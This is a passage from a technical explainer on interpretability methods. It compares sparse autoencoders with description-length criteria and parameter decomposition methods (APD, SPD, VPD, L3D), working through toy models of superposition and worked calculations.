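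These learned dictionaries are not more compact than the planted features if one counts active latents. In a typical setting, about 115 of the 256 latents were active on each input, compared with about six planted features. But training penalised the sum of the activation strengths, not the number of active latents, and a single-step encoder may be unable to recover the planted features exactly. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the optimisation is responsible. In theory, the best dictionary for two nested features with exact codes merges them, but training on 256 features didn't produce that either.

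### Counting bits instead of active latents

Ayonrinde and Pearce argue that SAEs should minimise description length instead of the number of active latents. For L active latents out of a dictionary of D, with B bits for each strength, they estimate the length of a message as at most about

L × (B + log₂ D).

Each active latent costs B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits for its identity. The paper applies this formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and seven bits per strength, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs only one active latent, which takes about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) So the SAE has the shortest description, even though the giant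 dictionary is sparser. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its reconstruction is imperfect.

Description length can also prevent some feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones (a problem that weight-based methods share). Suppose two planted features are independent and each is active on 20 per cent of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version is sparser, with an average of 0.36 active latents instead of 0.4. But if each latent's activity is coded separately as a yes or no, it takes 1.51 bits per input, compared with 1.44 for the two-latent version. The three-latent version takes fewer bits if the two features usually occur together. If each is still active on 20 per cent of inputs and both are active on 15 per cent,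 it takes 1.18 bits, while the two-latent version still takes 1.44.

Whether it fixes absorption depends on the code. The table applies the same calculation to the parent and child from before.

| Dictionary | Code | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | each latent separately | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| Absorbing | each latent separately | 0.3 | 1.19 |
| Planted | child only if the parent is active | 0.4 | 1.16 |
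| Absorbing | parent only if parent-plus-child is inactive | 0.3 | 1.16 |

Under the ordinary code, the absorbing dictionary has a shorter description than the planted one, and it is also sparser. Ayonrinde and Pearce suggest sending the parent first and mentioning the child only when the parent is active. With this code, the planted dictionary has a shorter description than the absorbing one has under the ordinary code. But the absorbing dictionary's two latents never occur together, and a code that uses this fact gives it exactly the same length as the planted one. Both dictionaries describe the same three situations with the same probabilities, so their most efficient codes have the same length. A preference for the planted dictionary therefore has to come from the choice of code, for instance choosing a hierarchical code because people find hierarchies natural.

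Ayonrinde and Pearce trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, whose true features are unknown. The SAE with the shortest description learned latents resembling pen strokes, whereas sparser SAEs learned whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments. For evidence from planted features, Ayonrinde and Pearce cite 2023 experiments by Bricken and colleagues, in which an entropy measure reached a local minimum when the dictionary size matched the true number of features. These experiments support using description length to choose dictionary size, but they didn't test nested features, where the calculation above suggests that the ordinary code would fail.

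### Repairs tested on planted hierarchies

A Matryoshka SAE changes the criterion by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as does each longer list that includes them, and training minimizes the sum of the losses. In the parent-and-child example, suppose the first dictionary contains one latent, the second contains both, and each feature has a strength of 1. The planted dictionary, with the parent first, has a total loss of 0.1 + 0.7λ. The absorbing dictionary has a loss of 0.2 + 0.5λ if the parent's latent comes first and 0.2 + 0.4λ if the combined latent does. The planted dictionary has a lower loss than both versions when λ is below one-third.

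*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on a small planted tree of features. The Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the planted features, and the latents for parent features stayed active when their child features were present. An ordinary SAE showed absorption on the same data. Matryoshka SAEs also had the best recovery on SynthSAEBench, despite relatively poor reconstruction. They did badly in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but those features were independent, so there was no hierarchy for the nesting to capture.

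*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tried matching pursuit on synthetic hierarchies, using code from the Matryoshka experiments. Plascencia reports that the method captured structure that ordinary SAEs missed, but its poor recovery on SynthSAEBench suggests that this success doesn't carry over to thousands of overlapping features. Plascencia also points out that such repairs assume an SAE whose latents already roughly match the features. In his runs the latents mostly didn't match, and he leaves open whether a nested dictionary would do better there.

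## Turning description length into a training loss for weights

A sparse autoencoder is constrained only by activations, and different mechanisms can produce the same activations. Parameter decomposition also requires the proposed mechanisms to add up to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for the components that give the shortest description of what a network uses on each input. Two later methods from overlapping teams keep that aim but replace most of the training loss, usually because something in the previous version had failed.

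### What a component costs in bits

APD counts bits the same way as Ayonrinde and Pearce's formula for sparse autoencoders. Each component that matters on an input takes log₂ C bits to identify, where C is the number of components, plus α bits to specify its strength.

Components also differ in complexity, which Braun and colleagues measure by rank. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in a layer's input and writes along one direction in its output. A rank-two matrix is the sum of two such pieces, so describing it takes one name and two strengths. The cost of describing the network on an input x is therefore

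bits(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank),

where the sum runs over the components active on x, and "rank" means a component's total rank across all the weight matrices. With C = 100 and α = 8, an active rank-one component costs 14.6 bits and an active rank-two component costs 22.6. Two separate rank-one components cost 29.3.

The least secure step in this argument is adding bits for each rank of an active component. In an online discussion of APD, a reader pointed out that someone who only needs to know which components to switch on doesn't need a separate strength for each rank. One of the authors agreed that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying. But it is hard to drop, because if every active component took the same number of bits whatever its rank, the shortest description would usually be a single component containing the whole network, which takes no bits to identify (log₂ 1 = 0) and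 needs only one strength.

### When two parts count as one mechanism

Suppose a network needs two rank-one parts together on a fraction q of inputs, and exactly one of them on a fraction s. As separate components, they cost an average of

2q(log₂ C + α) + s(log₂ C + α)

bits per input. As one rank-two component, they cost

(q + s)(log₂ C + 2α).

The difference is q log₂ C − sα. Merging saves a name whenever the network needs both parts, and wastes a strength whenever it needs only one. So merging shortens the description if

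q log₂ C > sα.

Here are the average costs with C = 100, q = 10 per cent and s = 6 per cent:

| α | Two components | One merged component | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.81 bits | 3.62 bits | merged |
| 16 | 5.89 bits | 6.18 bits | separate |

The switch happens at an α of about 11. Both rows have the same weights and inputs, so whether the network has one mechanism here or two depends on the precision of the code. At α = 0, all the components merge into the original network, and as α approaches infinity, they all become rank one. Braun and colleagues describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition.

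Whether the two parts merge also depends on the rest of the network. With 10,000 components instead of 100, names are twice as long, and the two parts merge at α = 16 as well.

If an experimenter had planted the two parts as separate mechanisms, even a perfect search at α = 8 would merge them, and the error would come from the criterion. Toy networks with independent inputs hardly test for this error. If a network has 100 planted parts, each needed on a random 1 per cent of inputs, both parts of any given pair are needed on one input in 10,000, and exactly one is needed on about 2 per cent. Separate parts then give a shorter description for any α above about 0.03 bits. Success on such a network is therefore weak evidence that the criterion can separate mechanisms that often occur together.

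### Wrong parts that add up to the right weights

The bit count does not depend on the network's weights, so a component could produce the right output by any computation. APD therefore adds a faithfulness loss, which penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.

Components can sum to the original weights without reflecting how the network works, as the lookup table in the introduction illustrates. Braun and colleagues give a more general version, using expert networks that each specialise in one of the original network's tasks but perform it in a way unrelated to the original's. Each input needs only one expert, and adding a component equal to the original weights minus all the experts makes the sum exact.

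The problem appears even in a network with two weights that computes y = 3x₁ + 5x₂, where only one input is non-zero at a time. The natural components are (3, 0) and (0, 5). But the experts (3, 7) and (−4, 5) also work if we add the remainder (4, −7) to cancel the 7 and −4, which are arbitrary.

| Components kept | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 5 |
| Only the expert for that input | 3 | 5 |
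| Both experts | −1 | 12 |
| The expert for that input and the remainder | 7 | −2 |

Removing both unused components changes nothing, but removing only one gives the wrong answer. These experts therefore fail the same condition that excludes the lookup table, which is that unused components can be removed in any combination. Braun and colleagues extend the condition to partial removal. The natural components meet this condition, since (0, 5) contributes nothing when x₂ is zero.

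Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the condition also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of many. If one set of components explains the first input and another set explains the second, the union of the two sets has to work on both. The natural components meet this requirement because they combine into (3, 5), which is the network itself, but the two experts combine into (−1, 12), which is wrong on both inputs.

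The same trick can make a different compact mechanism look like the network's own. If we treat the constants of the hand-written OR–NAND network from the introduction as weights, we can split them into two components, the complete AND-NOT network and the difference between the two networks. The AND-NOT component computes XOR by itself, so a method that tested only complete removal would accept it as the mechanism of a network that actually computes OR and NAND. Its weight matrices have the same ranks as the original's, so in a network with many other components the description would be hardly any longer.

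Removing half of the difference reveals the substitution. The two hidden units then compute a − 0.5 and 0.5 − a, so exactly one is on for each input. The output unit computes h₁ + h₂ − 1, which is always 0, so it never turns on and gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong.

In principle, parameter decomposition can distinguish formulas that give identical outputs, but not in every case. The combined XOR network contains both formulas, and each gives the right output however much of the other remains, so either one could count as inactive.

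All of this assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity, and they consider it an empirical question whether it holds in networks larger than their toy models. Existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition seem to satisfy it, at least approximately.

### APD: gradients and a fixed number of components

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so the practical methods approximate the condition. APD estimates from gradients how much each component P_c matters. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in one weight w on one output f_o. Multiplying it by the component's value for that weight, and adding up over all weights, estimates the effect of removing the whole component. The attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs:

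A_c(x) = √( mean over o of ( Σ_w ∂f_o/∂w × P_c,w )² ).

APD keeps the k components with the largest attributions and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. In practice it makes the selection across a whole batch of inputs, so k is an average per input. The loss is

‖θ − Σ P_c‖² + β × D + α × Σ |λ|^p.

Here θ is the network's weights, and D measures how far the output with the selected components is from the original output. The last sum is over the singular values λ of the selected components' weight matrices. Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along one of its independent directions.

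The last term comes from the Schatten norm and stands in for rank, which gradient descent can't reduce directly. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1, which makes the term smaller when a matrix is concentrated in few directions. With p = 0.5, the term is 1 for a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 1, and about 1.41 for a matrix with two nonzero singular values of 0.5.

Matching the output may not be enough to identify the mechanism, particularly when the attributions are inaccurate. For some networks, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the selected components to reproduce some of the hidden activations. They avoided matching all of them because unused mechanisms can add noise that a later nonlinearity filters out, but they had no principled rule for choosing which to match.

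APD departs most from the bit count in requiring the user to fix k, the average number of active components, in advance. The formula counts log₂ C bits for each active component and lets their number vary. Choosing the sparsity of a sparse autoencoder poses the same difficulty. If k is too small, APD can lower its loss by putting several mechanisms into one component, and if k is too large, one mechanism can be spread over several components. Braun and colleagues also tried penalising the attributions directly, which needs no k, but in early trials this worked less well for reasons they couldn't identify.

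### SPD: learning what can be removed

Each APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times as much memory as the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced this cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to describe instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), needs no rank penalty because every subcomponent has rank one. SPD therefore also avoids a side effect of the Schatten term, which falls when a component's weights shrink even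 if its rank stays the same.

SPD also stops relying on gradients, which can give badly wrong estimates of the effect of removing a weight. For example, a unit might compute 3x but cap its output at 1. At x = 1, a tiny change in the weight doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Removing the weight would reduce the output from 1 to 0. APD would give this weight an attribution of zero although the network depends on it.

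SPD instead trains a very small neural network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. The only input to this predictor is how strongly the layer's activations point along v. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from complete removal to no removal, and if g is 0.3, it lies between 0.3 and 1. The loss is

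faithfulness + β₁ × (error with all matrices masked) + β₂ × (error with one matrix masked at a time) + β₃ × Σ g^p.

The loss includes the one-matrix term because masking everything at once gives a noisy training signal. Without the last term, the predictors could score perfectly by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. Training determines how many subcomponents are active, so the user no longer has to know k, though β₃ still sets the penalty for keeping a subcomponent active.

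Random masks also limit what the predictors can do. If SPD used g as the mask, the predictors could adjust it precisely and take over part of the computation. Since the mask is drawn at random between g and 1, the output can't depend on such fine adjustments. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training on masks equal to g would make an almost perfect match trivial to get, so the match would not show that the decomposition had captured the network's computation.

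Causal importance also behaves differently from the strength of a latent in a sparse autoencoder. With p = 2, splitting a latent of strength 1 into two identical latents of strength 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Splitting a necessary subcomponent raises the penalty from 1 to about 2, because both halves are still necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues think this explains why SPD can use exponents above 1, even though they would encourage splitting in a sparse autoencoder.

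SPD needs several subcomponents to represent a mechanism that has higher rank or spans several layers, and it has no procedure for grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily identify the groups in the toy networks because they knew the mechanisms. Their experiments therefore test whether SPD finds the right subcomponents, but not whether a general rule would group them into the planted mechanisms.

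### Whether the weights leave anything to find

In an online discussion of SPD, a reader objected to the faithfulness loss, which requires the pieces of a layer to sum to exactly its weights. A layer in superposition handles more features than it has dimensions, so the reader expected the pieces responsible for those features to sum to more than the weights. The reader argued that, with this requirement, SPD can only return the whole matrix unless there are few enough features to form an ordinary basis.

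In one example, a matrix copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. The input has three possible features, active one at a time, whose directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ have length 1 and lie at 120° to each other. A piece that reads f₁ and writes f₁ copies the first feature exactly, but the three pieces of this kind sum to 1.5 times the matrix. Each piece has to shrink to two-thirds of its size for the sum to be right, and then no piece is enough alone. On the input f₁, its own piece gives ⅔f₁ and the other two together add the remaining ⅓f₁. The network would need all three pieces on every input, whereas two pieces along perpendicular axes, which together make up the whole matrix, could do the same job.

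One author replied that this is the right answer if the network uses the matrix as a single linear map. A nonlinearity changes the result. Suppose each of three units computes the overlap of the input with one of the directions and outputs zero if the overlap is negative. On the input f₁, the overlaps are 1, −½ and −½, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0. Removing any share of the weights into the second and third units moves their overlaps closer to zero, but their outputs stay at zero. Three rank-one pieces now add up exactly to a matrix of rank two, and each input needs only one of them.

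The author also disputed the claim that mechanisms in superposition should sum to more than the weights. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but a network can't have more circuits than weights. In the theoretical constructions the author had worked on, the circuits' weights added up to the network's weights.

The reader then pointed to the matrices that carry an MLP's results back into the residual stream. The transformer's final output can read these results with no MLP nonlinearity in between, so SPD may fail to split the matrices. The author expected networks to use these matrices mostly as single linear maps, because reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise. The only measurement offered was a preliminary one from a small language model, where SPD had split one weight matrix into far more active pieces than the matrix had rows or columns.

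The objection therefore seems right about purely linear maps but not about networks in general. If an experimenter plants overlapping features in a linear layer, a correct decomposition should return one block, and that result shouldn't count as a miss.

### VPD: worst-case masks and a price on frequent use

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose 200 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.04 on some input, half up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the typical error is about 0.16. Removing only the subcomponents that push the output down gives an error of 4.

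Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add an adversary in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), their successor to SPD. The adversary is an optimiser that adjusts r in the mask formula to maximise the error. When they trained without the adversary, it could still find combinations that caused larger errors than random ones did.

An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, because mechanisms in superposition always interfere with each other a little. The 200 small shifts could be harmless noise that adds up only under a very particular choice of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise masks that do damage on many inputs, rather than masks tuned to the noise on a single input. For evaluation, they make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch. For training, they keep the adversary's values of r from one batch to the next and update them three times per training step.

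Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how much robustness a decomposition needs. Their main example is a language model with 67 million parameters, whose weights they split into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, with an average of 205 causally important at each position in the text. After 20 steps of adversarial adjustment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output drastically. They suggest judging robustness by the removals that researchers would realistically want to make.

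VPD also treats the faithfulness condition differently. SPD's subcomponents only approximately add up to the weights, so some of the computation could lie outside them. VPD makes the sum exact by treating the remainder of each weight matrix as an extra component, with its causal importance fixed at zero. The random and adversarial masks apply to this component too, so it causes errors in training if the network needs it or if it only cancels other components. A further penalty keeps it small.

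A single transformer replaces SPD's many small predictors and receives activations from all the decomposed matrices at once. Based on the dimensions given, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The description length doesn't include these weights. Leaving them out is defensible if the predictor only identifies which parts matter, but makes the protection against overly helpful masks more important.

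Another change concerns simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms, such as two that write to the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when its input pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty doesn't favor separating the two mechanisms. If each is needed at 100 positions and the positions don't overlap, the total is 200 uses whether or not they share a subcomponent.

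VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses n:

n × log₂(1 + n).

This is about 1,530 for one subcomponent with 200 uses and about 1,332 in total for two with 100 uses each, so splitting lowers the loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes a small error each time the network uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents need more precise weights. For example, if the error grows with the square of the rounding step, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per weight.

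An efficient code, however, gives frequent subcomponents shorter names, which would reward frequent use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't count this reduction in length, because they use the same number of bits for every name. Here too, the choice of code affects which decomposition is shortest.

The complete VPD loss is

β₁ × (worst-case error) + β₂ × (error with random masks) + β₃ × (importance penalty) + β₄ × (frequency penalty) + β₅ × (size of the remainder).

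The random masks now cover a randomly chosen subset of the matrices each time, which replaces SPD's two separate error terms.

### Grouping the pieces after training

VPD includes an explicit procedure for assembling subcomponents into components. It counts a group as active wherever any of its members is active, and minimises

Σ (positions where the group is active) × (log₂ k + α × rank),

where the sum runs over the groups and k is their number. This is APD's bit count, applied after training instead of during it. If two rank-one parts are equally common and there are many groups, the condition for merging them is the same as before. In the earlier example, each part is needed on 13 per cent of inputs, and on 77 per cent of those the other part is needed too. A researcher can therefore choose α by deciding how often two parts must coincide before they count as one mechanism.

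The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It chooses each merge partly at random, usually picking one of those that leave the shortest description, because always picking the very shortest could get it stuck. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped saving bits.

Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis because the individual subcomponents were fairly easy to interpret. Their procedure only groups parts that are active at the same position in the text, so it could miss an attention mechanism whose parts work at different positions.

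Grouping afterwards also makes the masks stricter than necessary. During training, VPD removes the pieces of a rank-two mechanism independently, although after grouping they would always be removed together. If the pieces cancel on some input, VPD has to mark both as important, even though the complete mechanism has no effect on that input.

### Which description should be shortest

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the nonlinear steps that lead from the input to the output. A short description of the weights is only a proxy for this, because the parts it lists may still interact in complicated ways. The frequency penalty corrects one case in which rank is a poor measure of complexity, and they say there may be others they haven't found.

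Ignoring the constants, both hand-written XOR networks have a rank-one weight matrix in each layer, so they have the same description length when measured by rank. But the OR–NAND form is shorter when measured in gates, if each NOT counts as one gate.

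## The toy model of superposition: five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on a network with ten weights and five constants. Elhage and colleagues introduced this toy model of superposition in 2022 to show that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. Training sets the weights, so the planted mechanisms are an inference about what training produced, but the network is small enough to check that inference by hand.

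### The network

The network computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x consists of five features. Each is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses the five features into two dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ maps the result back to five. The network then adds the constants b, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is trained to reproduce its input. A larger version passes 40 features through ten dimensions.

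Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the compressed layer. After training, the five columns often form a regular pentagon. Suppose each has length 1.2 and every constant is −0.45. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the numbers develop like this:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After WᵀW | 1.44 | 0.44 | −1.16 | −1.16 | 0.44 |
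| Output | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fifth features pick up 0.44 because their directions overlap with the first. The constants and the ReLU remove this interference.

Looking for large entries in WᵀW would be a poor way to find the mechanisms, because some interference is nearly as large as the signal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which their sizes overlap so much that no threshold separates them.

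### Why the columns should be the mechanisms

The proposed answer has one component per feature, containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. These five components add up to W, so they are faithful. Each has rank one, the simplest a component can be. They also satisfy minimality, because the first column alone gives 0.99 for the first feature and zero for the rest, just as the whole network does. Any combination of the other columns can be removed, since this only reduces interference that the ReLU would have discarded.

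Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one parts at right angles to each other, can't return this answer because it gives at most as many parts as the matrix's rank, which is two for W and ten for the larger network's matrix.

We can compare the candidates using APD's bit count. On average, 0.25 features are active per input, and 22.6 per cent of inputs have at least one active feature. We assume that both singular parts matter whenever any feature is active, and that each strength takes 8 bits.

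| Decomposition of W | Average bits per input |
|---|---|
| Five columns | 2.58 |
| Two singular parts | 4.07 |
| The whole matrix as one component | 3.62 |

The columns give the shortest description here. The whole matrix would give a shorter one if encoding a strength took fewer than about 2.9 bits, because the five columns merged together have a rank of only two.

Any other set of five components would have to be nearly the same as this one. If one component must be enough for the first feature, even when any amount of the others is removed, then the others can have almost nothing in the first column. Since the components add up to W, that one component must contain nearly the entire column. The same reasoning applies to every feature.

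Braun and colleagues call the columns "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth. They note that each mechanism should strictly include the feature's constant in b, but they simplify by leaving the constants out of the decomposition and treating them as always active.

Interference causes a more serious problem when the input contains two features that aren't neighbours on the pentagon. If both have strength 1, their directions mostly cancel, and the network outputs zero for both and 0.44 for the feature between them, which isn't in the input. Reproducing that error requires the absent feature's column. With these weights, about 1 per cent of inputs contain exactly two features that aren't neighbours, and in roughly half of those the features are strong enough to cause the error. The answer key is therefore very good for this network but not exact.

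### Scores for direction and length

Two scores measure how closely the learned components match the columns. For each feature j, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) compares column j of W with column j of every component and keeps the best match. The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) then compares the length of that best match with the original length:

MMCS = average over j of max over c of cos(P_c,j, W_j)

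ML2R = average over j of ‖P_best,j‖ / ‖W_j‖

Here P_c,j is column j of component c. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the right directions, since a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than four degrees. But APD's columns are 7 to 11 per cent too short, while SPD's are within about 1 per cent of the right length.

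APD's components for the small network still add up to W, so whatever is missing from one component must be in the others. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference causes this, because the selected components have to reproduce the network's noisy output and can do so better if each contains a little of the other features' columns. APD's simplicity penalty also favors smaller weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the faithfulness loss, because when the correct components shrink, other components have to make up the difference.

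SPD has no simplicity penalty. Its importance values may shrink, but this does little harm because a value of 0.95 lets a mask remove at most 5 per cent of the subcomponent.

APD's budget may have contributed to the mixing, but it is probably not the main cause. In the larger network, APD kept an average of one component per input, although two features are active on average. Yet the columns shrank less in that network than in the small one, where the budget of 0.211 was much closer to the average of 0.25 active features.

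The small network was also harder to decompose. Braun and colleagues describe APD's training on it as very brittle, and they got their result only after computing attributions from the sum of the learned components instead of the original network. This change didn't help in other settings. They blame the heavy interference in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD gave the same result across random seeds and needed less tuning, so a good decomposition does exist. APD's difficulties on this network therefore came mostly from its search and its approximations.

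### What the two scores can't detect

Because the scores use only the best match for each feature, they can be perfect even when the network has not been decomposed at all. If one component contained the whole of W and the others were empty, every column would match perfectly, and both scores would be exactly 1. Braun and colleagues' plots of the individual components rule this out for the small network.

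SPD has some protection because its subcomponents have rank one. All the non-zero columns of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line, and no two directions in a pentagon do, so matching all five directions requires at least five subcomponents. This protection depends on the geometry, because if two features had opposite directions, one subcomponent could contain both columns and still score 1 on each.

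Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case in their later paper on VPD, where 64 rank-one circuits share layers of width 21. The circuits form eight groups, each of which can be represented by a single rank-one matrix. VPD's frequency penalty is meant to split these eight matrices into 64.

The scores can also miss duplicates. Splitting a column into two equal halves would lower the length score to 0.5, but a full extra copy would go unnoticed if a third component cancelled it. Unused components don't affect the scores either. For the small network, Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents and checked their sizes separately. Five had each learned one column, and the other 15 were negligibly small.

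### An identity matrix in the middle

The planted mechanisms in W already have rank one, so they can't show whether a method would split a larger mechanism too finely. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix I, which copies its input unchanged, into the compressed layer:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

The right answer for W is still one subcomponent per feature. The identity matrix has rank two in the small network, so it needs two rank-one subcomponents. These should be active together on almost every input with an active feature. The total is seven subcomponents, or 50 in the larger network. A researcher would then group the identity matrix's subcomponents into one component.

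Sparse autoencoders tend to split features further as their dictionaries grow, and a linear map has no natural stopping point for this splitting. SPD's pieces have to add up to the weights, so finer splitting incurs a larger penalty, as in the earlier example of a copying matrix with three features. If the five features form a regular pentagon and each has its own piece, each piece would have to shrink to 40 per cent of its size, and the network would need all five pieces when two would be enough.

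SPD returned the expected number of subcomponents, seven in one network and 50 in the other. Its direction scores for W were again 1.000 in both networks, and its length scores were 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the mechanisms, but Bushnaq and colleagues give no scores for it, so we can't tell whether it split the identity matrix or went wrong elsewhere. The SPD result is good evidence that SPD doesn't split a purely linear map endlessly.

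The two pieces of the identity matrix are not unique. One pair reads and writes along the horizontal and vertical axes. Another uses the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

| First piece | Second piece | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36  0.48 | 0.64  −0.48 | 1  0 |
| 0.48  0.64 | −0.48  0.36 | 0  1 |

Any rotation of the axes gives another pair, and the directions don't have to be at right angles. If both pieces are always active, each loss is the same for every pair. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise say that the choice of directions in a similar block of another toy network doesn't matter, because the pieces always act together and have the right sum.

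In the five-feature network, the importance penalty slightly favors some choices of the two pieces over others. The pieces can be chosen so that the first feature needs only one of them and the second feature needs only the other. The remaining three features still need both, so the average is 1.6 pieces per feature instead of 2. This choice reflects how the features happen to lie in the layer, because the identity matrix treats all directions alike.

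The two recovery scores would be misleading for the identity matrix. The rotated pair in the table would score 0.8 for both direction and length, although it reconstructs the matrix perfectly. It makes more sense to check that the pieces sum to the matrix and are active together.

Researchers can also use this test outside toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a layer of a language model and adjusting SPD's settings until it recovers the matrix as one block. That would give them a known mechanism in a network whose other mechanisms are unknown.

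### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Parameter decomposition can also start from how the output responds to changes in the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, call their version of this L3D. It works in four steps:

1. Take an input and pick the network's output on another random input as a reference.
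2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights. This shows how small changes in the weights would bring the output closer to the reference or move it further away.
3. Learn a set of low-rank directions in the space of all the weights.
4. Keep only the most strongly used directions, and adjust the set until they reconstruct the gradients as well as possible.

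L3D's directions don't have to add up to the network's weights. They always have length 1, and their sign is arbitrary, so the length score doesn't apply to them. Given five rank-one directions, L3D found one for each of the network's five features, nearly parallel to the original columns. It left 19 per cent of the gradients unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active. Changing the weights along one direction mainly affected inputs containing its feature, and a large enough change switched the feature off.

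This agrees with APD and SPD, but L3D had an easier task than SPD because it was given the right number of parts. Chrisman and colleagues also point out that the toy model's mechanisms don't overlap, since each weight belongs to only one feature. They therefore trained a network to compute mixtures of ten features through five dimensions, which forces the features to share weights. L3D found one direction per feature, with an error of 6.4 per cent. The mixing coefficients they calculated from these directions matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92.

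The rank of the mechanisms was harder to recover. In a network with 30 features, each group of five was always active or inactive together, so Chrisman and colleagues expected six mechanisms of rank five. Given eight rank-three directions, L3D found the six groups and left two directions unused. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so a preference for low rank would have selected much simpler mechanisms than expected. Either the expected rank was too high, or reconstructing gradients is too weak a test to reveal that rank.

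The number of parts was also less certain when the network had to square five numbers using several nonlinear layers. With five directions, L3D found one for each number but left an error of 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues think this was partly because their budget allowed only half a direction per input on average. With three directions, L3D covered only three of the numbers, and with ten or 15 the error fell further. L3D doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights, and it was this requirement that limited splitting in the identity test.

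They also ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that supports the others and that every output depends on. L3D looks for directions that matter a lot for some inputs and little for others. The inserted identity matrix would be a hard case for that criterion, because almost every active input depends on it.

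## One hundred functions in fifty neurons: two methods, two answers, and a disputed ground truth

Researchers agreed on the correct answer for the identity matrix because the experimenters had inserted it themselves. Researchers also ran APD and SPD on a network in which training may have produced a similar always-active matrix. The two methods gave different answers about that matrix, and researchers later questioned whether the network does what its designers thought.

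### The compressed computation model

Braun and colleagues built the network to have more functions to compute than neurons to compute them with. Its input has 100 features. Each is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average one feature is active. Each feature has its own direction, chosen at random and then fixed, in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream through a matrix W_in and writes back through a matrix W_out. The network's output for feature i is whatever the stream then contains along that feature's direction. Training adjusts the MLP to bring this output close to

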